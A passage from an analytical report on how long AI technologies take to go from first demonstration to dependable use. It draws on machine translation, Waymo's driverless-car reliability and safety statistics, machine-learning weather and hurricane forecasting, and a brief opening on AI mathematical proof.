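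An independent evaluation found that the raw output reached 80% of the quality of unrevised human translation, but correcting it took so much work that the finished text cost 18.3 Canadian cents a word, against 14.5 for human translation. To break even, the system would have needed to translate at least six million words a year, which meant expanding beyond hydraulics. When the team tried it on electronics manuals, the grammar worked well, but the dictionary's restrictions on which words could go together hurt more than they helped. The Canadian government stopped funding the project, and the group disbanded.

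These two projects are close to a controlled comparison of how the range of tasks affects delay. In the same decade, the same group built two systems for the same pair of languages, one of which ran daily for years while the other never entered service. A forecaster who had treated METEO as a demonstration of "technical translation" would have expected a working system for the manuals within a few years.

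### From written rules to language models

General-purpose systems continued to need human correction. Pigott (1993) recalled that in 1976 Systran, a commercial system the European Commission was trying out, translated "on the other hand" into French as *sur l'autre main*, which refers to an actual hand. A programmer could fix that phrase, but there were always more phrases to fix. Heymans (1995) found that professional translators still had to correct the output of general-purpose systems.

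Statistical translation, which IBM researchers developed from the late 1980s, replaced most of the hand-written rules with probabilities estimated from human translations. The program could learn from millions of sentence pairs which translation was likely in a given context, so handling a wider range of text required more data instead of more linguists. Google offered statistical translation free on the web from 2006. In 2016 it began switching to neural networks, which process a whole sentence at once and produce much more fluent text. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports that large language models have since partly overcome those networks' trouble with long inputs and their reliance on translated text for training.

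Current systems do so well on the usual tests that these barely distinguish between them. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) gave *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, their report on the field's main annual contest, the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". They chose more complex source texts, supplied them as whole documents and had professional annotators mark the errors.

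Zouhar and colleagues asked contributors for examples that leading models mistranslate. Each contributor also supplied a correct translation and rules for what a translation must get right. The platform accepted an example only if no more than two of about ten models passed. One example reads "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", and every leading model tested used the Czech word for a female nurse. On the 911 examples selected for evaluation, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed between 37% and 44%, depending on which model checked the translations. Google Translate passed fewer than 4%.

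Zouhar and colleagues make clear that these percentages are not the success rates a typical user would see. Contributors chose sentences that models failed to translate, whereas Garvin had chosen sentences that would translate successfully. The success rate on ordinary documents is certainly much higher. When the researchers showed models the rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%, but it reached only 13% when the models wrote their own rules first. The models could usually produce a correct translation once given the rules, but they did not identify what made the sentence difficult on their own.

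That limits how far a system can check its own work. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, generate many candidate translations and have language models vote between pairs of them. This improves quality when the judging model picks the better candidate, but it can't help if that model also misses the nurses' sex. People can also miss such errors. Fluent annotators who rated translations without seeing the rules gave the human versions 81 points out of 100 and Gemini's 77. Once they saw the rules, the scores were 91 and 68.

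### One demonstration, several delays

The table counts each delay from January 1954. The standards are informal, and the second date is a judgement.

| Use | Standard | Date met | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian weather bulletins | No revision of the sentences the system accepts | 1977 | 23 years |
| Gist of a web page in a major language | An ordinary reader can usually follow the main points | Between 2006 and 2016 | 52 to 62 years |
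| Legal or medical documents with no reviewer | A serious error in at most one document in a hundred | Not shown by December 2026 | More than 72 years |

A less demanding reader might date dependable gist translation to the 1990s, when free web translators first appeared, or even to the 1960s for physicists willing to work through rough output. It came later for speakers of languages with little digitised text, and some still don't have it.

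For legal and medical documents, only a lower limit on the delay is known. Suppose a hospital accepts a serious error in one of every hundred consent forms, each 50 sentences long. About 99.98% of sentences must then be free of serious errors, and to show this with 95% confidence, a tester would have to check some 15,000 independent sentences and find no serious errors. Neither the annual contest nor the collection of hard examples was designed to measure this. The tester would also need experts who agree on what counts as an error, and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that agreement between annotators varies widely with the language pair, the subject and the marking scheme. Current models may already meet the standard for some routine documents, but a hospital has no good way to tell which ones.

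The 1954 demonstration misled many people, and Hutchins thinks it made sponsors far too generous. People often cite it as proof that demonstrations mislead, but Dostert was right that translation was feasible and that technical fields would come before everyday language. His forecast was 18 years too early even for weather bulletins in a single pair of languages, and around half a century too early for general text. Forecasters should have seen from the published limits on words and rules that the result covered very little of the language.

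Observers could have learned much more by bringing their own sentences to translate. In September 1961, at a conference in Teddington, England, a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had recently left Georgetown, showed excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda*. Hutchins reports that the audience asked to try other Russian texts and the demonstrators refused.

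## Driverless cars, 1995 to 2026

A driving mistake can kill, while a mistranslated sentence usually wastes some of the reader's time, so driverless cars had to become extremely reliable before anyone could use them unattended. Their makers and regulators have published counts of miles, crashes and human interventions, which a forecaster can use to estimate how long each additional nine of reliability took (from 99% to 99.9%, for example).

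### From Pittsburgh to Phoenix

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that a computer steered for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They worked the accelerator and brake, and steered the remaining miles themselves. Most of the route was highway, so the trip demonstrated lane-keeping but provided little evidence about driving on city streets.

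In the next landmark demonstration, the cars had no people inside, but they also faced no traffic. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered a prize for a race across the Mojave Desert. In 2004 no entrant got much beyond seven miles. On 8 October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. The organisers supplied the route as a list of map coordinates two hours before the start.

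Google began its project in 2009, when about a dozen engineers fitted a Prius with off-the-shelf sensors and a PC, according to the University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”* (2025). The team set out to drive 100,000 miles on public roads and to complete ten 100-mile routes without the safety driver stepping in, and had done both by about 2010, after a year and a half. This was the first demonstration of the whole task in ordinary traffic, but the team could retry a route after a failure. A car that needed help every 50 miles on average would finish a 100-mile route unaided 14% of the time, and would have a 77% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

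On 20 October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. The car's top speed was 25 miles per hour. Google picked the neighbourhood and announced the ride more than a year later.

The project became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo started charging for rides around Phoenix in 2018, mostly with safety drivers on board. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public in some of the city's suburbs, which have wide streets and little rain. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024 (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

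### The service in 2026

Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that its weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. Waymo still gave the figure as "more than half a million" in November, but the forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that driverless mileage grew from 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million by late November.

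Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. At about five million more a week, the total would be roughly 380 million by the end of November. In the five metropolitan areas Waymo analysed, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, whoever was at fault. Waymo puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies about 185 crashes where 1,026 were expected. Chance alone could move a count of 185 by about 15% either way, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%. The estimate of the human crash rate adds more uncertainty.

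IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion, although it relied on Waymo for the mileage. From the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, its researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

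Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars in California had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, down from about ten in the previous quarter. These figures count any contact, however minor. But remote staff helped the cars as often as before, 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles. These staff mostly advise a stopped car, for instance on which lane to take. If a forecaster defines dependable driving as driving with no human help, Waymo has not achieved it.

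Waymo has not achieved dependable service on freeways either. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US 101, and a day later another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The time for permission in the wait formula can therefore start again after a service opens.

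### Five years or more than thirty

The delay depends heavily on which demonstration starts the clock and which service stops it.

| First demonstration | Driverless rides for the public in part of Phoenix (2020) | Half a million paid rides a week (2026) | Driving anywhere a person can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer steering across the US (1995) | 25 years | 31 years | More than 31 years |
| Desert race (2005) | 15 years | 21 years | More than 21 years |
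| Google's ten routes (2010) | 10 years | 16 years | More than 16 years |
| Austin ride (2015) | 5 years | 11 years | More than 11 years |

Google's ten routes are the best starting point for most purposes. The earlier demonstrations left out part of the task, and a forecaster who starts from the Austin ride in 2015 misses the five years of engineering that Google did between the two. The endpoint should match the use. Counting from 2010, the delay was ten years for a service in a carefully chosen suburb and 16 years for a national taxi business. Cars that would make a driving licence unnecessary have not yet arrived.

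These delays are all from the most successful company, and some of its competitors gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, a year after California suspended their permit. An investor who had picked one of these companies after a good demonstration would never have seen it run a mature service.

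### Constant work per nine

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, called this kind of progress a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work.

The wait formula already assumes that each nine takes the same time, T. If a nine takes an amount of work w and the company does v of it in a year, then T = w/v. With N nines still missing,

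delay = N × w/v + L

where L again covers testing, cost and permission. N depends only on the ratio of today's failure rate to the required one, so it makes little difference whether the forecaster counts failures per mile or per decision, provided both rates use the same unit.

Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in about five years, which puts T between 1.7 and 2.5 years. Waymo's annual reports to California imply a slower pace. Safety drivers had to take over once every 1,244 miles of testing in the 2015 report and once every 29,945 miles in the 2020 report, a 24-fold improvement. That is 1.4 nines in five years, so T was about 3.6 years. This figure is rough because companies decided for themselves which takeovers to count and the test routes changed. If a car fails on one drive in ten and the target is one in 100,000, it is four nines short. Closing that gap would take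 7 to 10 years at Karpathy's pace and 14 at Waymo's, before adding L.

In a talk at the startup investor Y Combinator, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, estimated that a working demonstration is at best 1% of the work. He said that each further nine of reliability takes ten times the effort of the last, according to Summify's summary of the talk, *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*.

These claims conflict if "work" means the same thing in both. If the demonstration is the first nine of reliability and every nine takes the same amount of work, a demonstration that is 1% of the work leaves 99 more nines, which is more than any use requires. If each nine takes ten times as much work as the one before, the first three take 1, 10 and 100 units, and the demonstration is 0.9% of the total after only two more nines.

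The elapsed time does not directly match either version. Google's demonstration took a year and a half and the rest took about 15 years, so the demonstration accounted for roughly 9% of the time. If it was also 1% of the work, the average pace of work afterwards was about ten times as fast. Waymo had many more engineers, cars and computers by then, so the work needed for each additional nine of reliability could rise steeply while the time it took rose much less.

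### Reliability-growth models

Engineers have studied this pattern since the 1960s. In 1964 J. T. Duane of General Electric plotted the failures of jet engines, generators and other machines during development, and found that the average failure rate fell as a power of the total time the machines had run. Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later turned this into a statistical model. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures in the first M miles is

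F(M) = λM^(1 − α)

and the failure rate at that point is the slope of this curve, (1 − α)λM^(−α). The constant λ sets the initial level, and the exponent α describes how quickly testing and repair reduce the failure rate. Development programmes have typically had exponents between about 0.3 and 0.6.

Suppose a fleet has ten failures in its first million miles and α is 0.5. The model predicts 20 failures by four million miles and 100 by 100 million. The failure rate falls from five per million miles at the one-million mark to 0.5 at 100 million, so the fleet has gained one nine by driving 100 times as far. In general, each additional nine requires 10^(1/α) times the accumulated miles. Dolgov's tenfold effort per nine corresponds to an α of 1.

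To estimate the exponent from a test record, an analyst notes the mileage Mᵢ at which each of n failures happened and computes

1 − α = n / Σ ln(M/Mᵢ)

where M is the total mileage. If most failures came early, the logarithms are large and α is high. If the failures are evenly spread, α comes out near zero and the product is not improving.

These models seem to leave no room for constant work per nine, since each nine needs vastly more miles than the one before. But a successful company's fleet also grows. If accumulated miles multiply by g every year, the failure rate falls by a factor of g^α every year, and the time to gain one nine is

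T = 1 / (α × log₁₀ g)

With α = 0.5 and miles tripling every year, T, the time needed to add each nine, is 1/(0.5 × 0.477), or about 4.2 years. The second nine takes 100 times the miles of the first but the same 4.2 years. Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work can therefore hold for calendar time, and for the effort of a team of constant size, while the miles follow Duane's law.

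| Yearly growth in accumulated miles | Years per nine if α = 0.3 | If α = 0.5 | If α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 13.1 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 times | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

This works only if exponential growth continues, and Waymo's growth has slowed. Its total was 96 million miles in June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 270 million a year later, 2.8 times as many. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total through September. Together with the other quarterly totals, it implies that Waymo added about 31, 44, 49 and 50 million miles in successive quarters. At 6 million miles a week, the total would grow about 1.8 times over the next year, the rate in the table's first row. If the fleet then stopped growing, the next nine at α = 0.5 would take about 120 years.

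Simulation can add miles much faster than road driving. By 2018, Waymo had driven 10 million miles on public roads and was about to reach 7 billion in simulation (Waymo 2018). It now simulates tens of billions of miles a week, yet Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that nothing replaces driving without a person in the car, because real roads produce situations that simulations and human supervisors hide. Waymo has an interest in this view, since it has more such miles than its American competitors. Still, if simulated miles were nearly as useful as real ones, the construction zones should not have been a problem for so long.

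Waymo's own record gives different exponents for different failures. Between 2015 and 2018 its road miles grew about sevenfold and the distance between takeovers about ninefold, an exponent near 1. That probably overstates the effect of road testing, because the simulated miles were growing too. The improvement has been much slower for crashes that caused injury. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* describes an early release, at 22 million miles, that put these crashes 73% below the human rate. At 270 million miles the reduction was 82%, so the rate fell from 27% of the human one to 18% while the miles grew twelvefold. The exponent is only 0.16, and at that pace gaining one nine would take more than a million times the miles. Crashes that set off an airbag did not become rarer relative to human driving. The reduction was 84% in the early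 release and 82% in Waymo (2026), at 220 million miles.

Waymo's software kept improving, but other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes, and the software can avoid only some of them. Once it was safer than human drivers in one place, Waymo also used much of its further progress to drive in new cities and on faster roads, whereas the growth models describe a product whose conditions of use stay the same.

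The models also assume that repairs work. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, federal investigators opened an inquiry into the repair in November 2026, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened since the company finished installing it. A fleet can accumulate miles quickly without becoming any less prone to a failure that its engineers have not managed to fix.

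### How many miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars had exactly that rate, the probability of n miles without a death would be (1 − 0.0000000109)^n. Setting it equal to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives

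n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required for evidence about deaths. The same calculation for injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, gives only 3.9 million miles, so evidence about injuries came much sooner.

Measuring the death rate, rather than just bounding it, takes a longer record. The relative uncertainty in a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take about 8.8 billion miles.

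Waymo passed 275 million miles in July 2026 but has not met RAND's condition, which requires that there be no deaths in those miles. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after running into the back of a Waymo and being struck by another car. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Waymo caused the death. But the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these.

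With three deaths, the 95% upper limit is 7.75 expected deaths, up from 3.0 with none, and the required distance rises to about 710 million miles. At roughly 380 million miles, the record is compatible with a death rate nearly twice the human one. Waymo is probably much safer than that, given its low rate of serious injuries. At the current pace, showing from deaths alone that its death rate is below the human one would take until about the end of 2027, even if nobody else died in a crash with a Waymo.

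RAND's calculation also treats the car as a fixed product, although Waymo has changed its software many times and no longer uses the versions that drove the oldest miles. Its benchmark, the national death rate, includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo does little or no driving. Comparing Waymo with people driving on the same city streets would be fairer, and could require more miles or fewer.

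### Missed forecasts

Many of the people who knew these systems best expected them far too early.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | 2012 | 2017 | Waymo opened its service in part of Phoenix in 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla: complete autonomy in about two years | 2015 | 2017 | Tesla's customers still had to supervise their cars |
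| Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2016 | 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| John Zimmer, Lyft: driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2016 | 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |
| Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

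Brin's forecast was the most accurate of these, though it was three years early for one small area. Musk kept predicting a date one or two years away for years. By 2019, someone following these forecasts could have learned that they contained almost no information about the pace of progress, because a date that is postponed by a year every year implies no progress.

A smooth ride is persuasive but weak evidence of reliability. Karpathy took one in an early Google car around 2014, found it perfect and thought the technology was very close. But 20 miles without an error rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about one every seven miles. On a ride that short, a passenger could not tell a car that fails every thousand miles from one that fails every million, which is three nines more reliable.

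Waymo may miss its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which Levin reported in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. FutureSearch expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 weekly rides early in 2027, with a 90th percentile of 880,000.

Pessimists made mistakes too. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The New Division of Labor* (2004) that a left turn across oncoming traffic involved too many factors for anyone to write down the rules. Engineers later avoided this problem by training programs on recorded driving. Levy and Murnane had judged the task by the methods of their day, whereas Musk and Zimmer underestimated how much remained to be done once the basic method worked.

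### Are cars a poor guide to software?

Many people object that the slow progress of driverless cars is irrelevant to most software, because a car's failures can kill. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that a chatbot user can ask again after a bad answer, but nobody can "hit refresh" on a moving car. Dolgov adds that a car must respond within milliseconds, that there is no equivalent of the internet to train it on, and that its makers need a high level of confidence before the first ride.

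The objection is largely right about the required success rate, because people who test code or check a drafted letter before using it can tolerate frequent failures. Software companies can also shorten the testing stage by releasing a product early and learning from its mistakes. And a program can attempt a million tasks overnight, so total testing can grow much faster than a fleet's mileage. At α = 0.5, tenfold yearly growth in testing would cut the time per nine from 4.2 years to two.

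But the objection does not apply to all software. Karpathy argues that production code resembles driving because a single mistake can expose the personal records of millions of people. An agent that makes payments or deletes files without asking also gets no second attempt. A forecaster should therefore give the driverless-car record more weight for software that acts irreversibly than for software whose work someone checks. Even for software that acts irreversibly, the record is more useful for estimating how many nines of reliability are missing than how many years each will take.

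## Weather forecasting by machine learning, 2022 to 2026

Machine-learning weather forecasts took three years to go from their first direct comparison with the best physical model to round-the-clock public service, while driverless taxis took ten years to reach public service in a single suburb. Meteorologists could run a new model on past weather to measure its accuracy before anyone relied on it.

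Since the 1950s, weather services have forecast by simulation, in which a computer starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture will move. A machine-learning model instead learns from decades of records how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, and produces a forecast in seconds or minutes on a few chips. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF also runs the physical model that developers usually try to beat.

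### Three models in one year

Researchers had experimented with coarse machine-learning forecasts since about 2018. In February 2022, *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues) presented the first global machine-learning model detailed enough to compare directly with ECMWF's model, with grid points about 30 kilometres apart. Its forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's for up to three days ahead and less accurate after that.

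Meteorologists often judge a model by how well it predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about five and a half kilometres up, because the pattern of these heights shows where the large weather systems are. In five-day forecasts, FourCastNet's typical error was about 47 metres, compared with 34 for ECMWF's physical model. In November 2022 Huawei's *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) cut the error to 30 metres and beat the physical model on every variable tested, in forecasts from an hour to a week ahead. A month later Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather on 99% of the measures the two teams had in common.

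Bi and colleagues quote earlier researchers who thought that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" before machine learning could outperform physical models. Pathak and colleagues had been more optimistic. They expected that their model could match the physical ones with more resources and development, but they didn't say when. Another team's model matched them nine months later.

### Testing GraphCast on the weather of 2018

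*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a particularly careful test. The researchers trained candidate models on weather data from 1979 to 2015 and used 2016 and 2017 to choose between them. Neither they nor the training software had access to data from later years until the design was final. They then retrained the chosen design on all the data through 2017 and used it to make two ten-day forecasts from each day of 2018, about 730 in all, to compare with those ECMWF had issued at the time.

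The scorecard covered 69 quantities, such as temperature or wind at a particular height, each forecast at 20 lead times from 12 hours to ten days. GraphCast had the smaller average error on 90.3% of these 1,380 targets, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%. Most of the targets where it had the larger error were in the stratosphere. When the two highest levels were excluded, its error was significantly smaller on 99.7% of the remaining targets.

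Two features of the test could have favoured GraphCast unfairly. First, ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere at midnight or noon (Universal Time) uses observations from up to nine hours later, which a real forecaster would not have. Lam and colleagues therefore started GraphCast only at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., when ERA5 uses observations from up to three hours later, as ECMWF's own starting data do. Second, a vague forecast can have a lower average error than a sharp one. When the team blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount minimised their error, GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of the targets.

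The million scores (1,380 targets times 730 forecasts) are weaker evidence than a million independent scores would be, because temperatures at neighbouring heights rise and fall together and forecasts that start 12 hours apart cover nearly the same weather. If only weather a week apart counts as independent, 2018 supplied 52 trials. That is still plenty for comparing average errors, and anyone could check the result by running the model on another year.

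Testing on past records works here because a forecast does not change the weather. Researchers can give a new model the exact conditions of 10 October 2018 and compare its forecast with what happened. A recorded car journey is much less useful for testing a driving system, because it can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had braked earlier. Past records are also a reliable test only if future weather resembles them. When Lam and colleagues tested the version of their model trained on data up to 2017 on the weather of 2021, it was still competitive with the physical model, though versions trained on more recent data did better.

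The existing model also set the standard the new one had to beat. No weather forecast is exactly right, so users wanted smaller errors than the existing model's, and the same test measured both. For average weather, the new model had no more nines of reliability to gain under the wait formula by the end of 2022. The rest of the delay was L, the time for testing, cost and permission.

### From test to daily service

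ECMWF built a machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). After an experimental phase, it went into full operation on 25 February 2025 with the same 24-hour support as the physical model, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). That was about three years after the FourCastNet paper and two years and three months after Pangu-Weather. A version that produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts showing the range of likely outcomes, followed on 1 July 2025. ECMWF reports that forecast errors several days ahead are typically 5% to 15% lower than the physical model's.

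The delay was short partly because ECMWF, which had to adopt the technology, already had nearly everything it needed. It owned the training archive, scored its forecasts every day and had customers waiting for them. *AIFS* (2024) describes how its developers connected the new model to the existing tools for checking and distributing forecasts. Similarly, *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) reports that researchers at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology ran AIFS forecasts through the software the bureau uses to correct systematic errors in physical forecasts. They changed no settings, and accuracy improved about as much as it did for physical forecasts.

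Adoption was also easy to reverse. ECMWF kept the physical model running and announced a major upgrade to it in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). A forecaster who distrusts one model's output can look at the other's. Running the machine-learning model alongside the physical one takes little extra computing.

But the machine-learning models are not fully independent of the physical system. As of 2024, they took their starting picture of the atmosphere from it, and ERA5 itself comes from combining observations with a physical model. The three-year delay therefore leaves out decades of work that the new models depend on. A forecaster should expect a longer delay in a field without such records.

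### Hurricanes

In June 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center were seeing live predictions from its experimental models alongside those of physical models. The center began using them in its official forecasts that season. New hurricane models usually take years to refine, but DeepMind's "came out of the gate in first place", the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told NPR (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

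The formal results came out on 6 August 2026, after the model had been in use for a storm season. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) summarises a test on storms from 2023 and 2024. The model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and size were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade.

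A referee for the Nature paper *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) objected that the scoring counted only cases in which every model predicted the storm, which favours a model that misses many storms but does well on the few it predicts. The referee also warned that live forecasting is much harder than the usual tests on past data, but had checked live forecasts from a version of the paper's model and found that it predicted storm strength better than existing models did.

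*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports the model's live scores for 2026 up to 6 September. Its errors in predicting storm paths were as much as 30% smaller at five days than those of the center's official forecasts, and its errors in predicting strength were about the same. In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore at Destin, Florida. Conventional models had first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google's model pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start. Three days ahead, it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, whereas the main physical ensembles predicted it a day or more too late (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

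These comparisons are not entirely independent of Google. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, compiled the season's scores, and a company founded by Wallace Hogsett, the center's former top science officer, analysed Isaias. Franklin and Hogsett both co-wrote the Nature paper. Still, the official forecasts and the storms' actual paths are public, so a large error in the scores would be easy to find.

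The hurricane model is not yet dependable by this report's definition, because people step in on every forecast. The center blends several models, and its forecasters smooth out sudden changes. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the smallest track errors, but its predicted track at first shifted far more than the official forecast did. An evacuation order is hard to take back six hours later, so the center accepts slightly larger errors to keep its advice steadier. Because of these checks, forecasters could use the model before it was reliable enough to use unchecked, which shortened the delay.

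### Storm strength and rare extremes

The most persistent weakness of machine-learning models has been underestimating the strength of violent storms. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* links this to smoothing, which improves average accuracy but flattens extremes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing 100-knot winds to the one it hits and 20-knot winds to the other. A model that picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 80 knots in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 3,200. A model that predicts 60 knots for both towns is always wrong by 40 knots, so its average squared error is only 1,600. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore leads it to predict 60 knots, although neither town will have winds of that speed.

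Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that the AIFS weather model underestimated wind speeds in tropical cyclones from 2025 by almost 29 knots on average. Without changing the model, they trained a second program to predict its errors, using storms from 2016 to 2024. The correction reduced the average bias on the 2025 storms to about 2 knots. For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, the typical error fell from around 70 knots to 23. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) found in *AIFS-TC* that the corrected forecasts were competitive with the best operational ones from 12 hours to seven days ahead.

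Google instead trained its hurricane model on the recorded paths and strengths of nearly 5,000 storms as well as on global weather. The two approaches performed about equally well on the 2025 storms, but the European correction was still a prototype in August 2026 and covered only the single forecast, not the ensemble. Lowry advised readers to stay wary of the European AI ensemble's strength forecasts for the rest of the season.

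A machine-learning model can forecast a tropical cyclone's position better than a physical model does but its winds less accurately. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the method behind Google's hurricane model, forecast location better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored (95% interval roughly 77% to 96%). However, FGN's peak winds were too weak, and the physical ensemble's were closer to the truth. The study took winds from FGN's global weather maps, whereas Google's hurricane model also predicts each storm's strength directly, which probably explains why the hurricane model does better in the official comparisons.

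The ensembles also have calibration errors. Google's newer model predicted path and strength slightly better than its predecessor, but *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that the model's ranges for strength and size tended to be too narrow, and narrower than the predecessor's. An emergency manager who prepares for the worst case in the ensemble could therefore prepare for too weak a storm, even though the central forecast had improved.

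There is less evidence about rain. FourCastNet underestimated the most extreme rainfall by about 35%, compared with 15% for the physical model. Lam and colleagues excluded rain from their scorecard because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases. AIFS now predicts rain about 10% better than the physical model several days ahead, but that average mostly reflects ordinary rain.

Forecasts of very rare events remain the hardest to judge, because even a long archive contains few such events. Lam and colleagues found GraphCast better than the physical model at predicting unusual heat five and ten days ahead, but they defined unusual as the hottest 2% of days. An event that strikes a given place once a century has only a 32% chance of appearing there in 39 years of training data. Pooling many places provides more examples, but they are not independent, because a single heatwave covers many places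 at once. Chalumeau and colleagues cite earlier studies that found serious shortcomings on record-breaking weather, mostly in models that produce a single forecast. The 2025 and 2026 results show much smaller errors in storm location and, in the systems built or corrected for it, storm strength. They include too few record-breaking events to establish how often the newer models would fail on one.

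## Mathematical proof, 2024 to 2026

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so even a system that nearly always fails can produce results that people can trust. In July 2024, AI systems solved four of the six problems in a contest for school students, and in November 2026 an AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Yet in a test published in September 2026, the best of five models settled only 2 of 68 open problems with one attempt at each.

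### From silver to gold in a year

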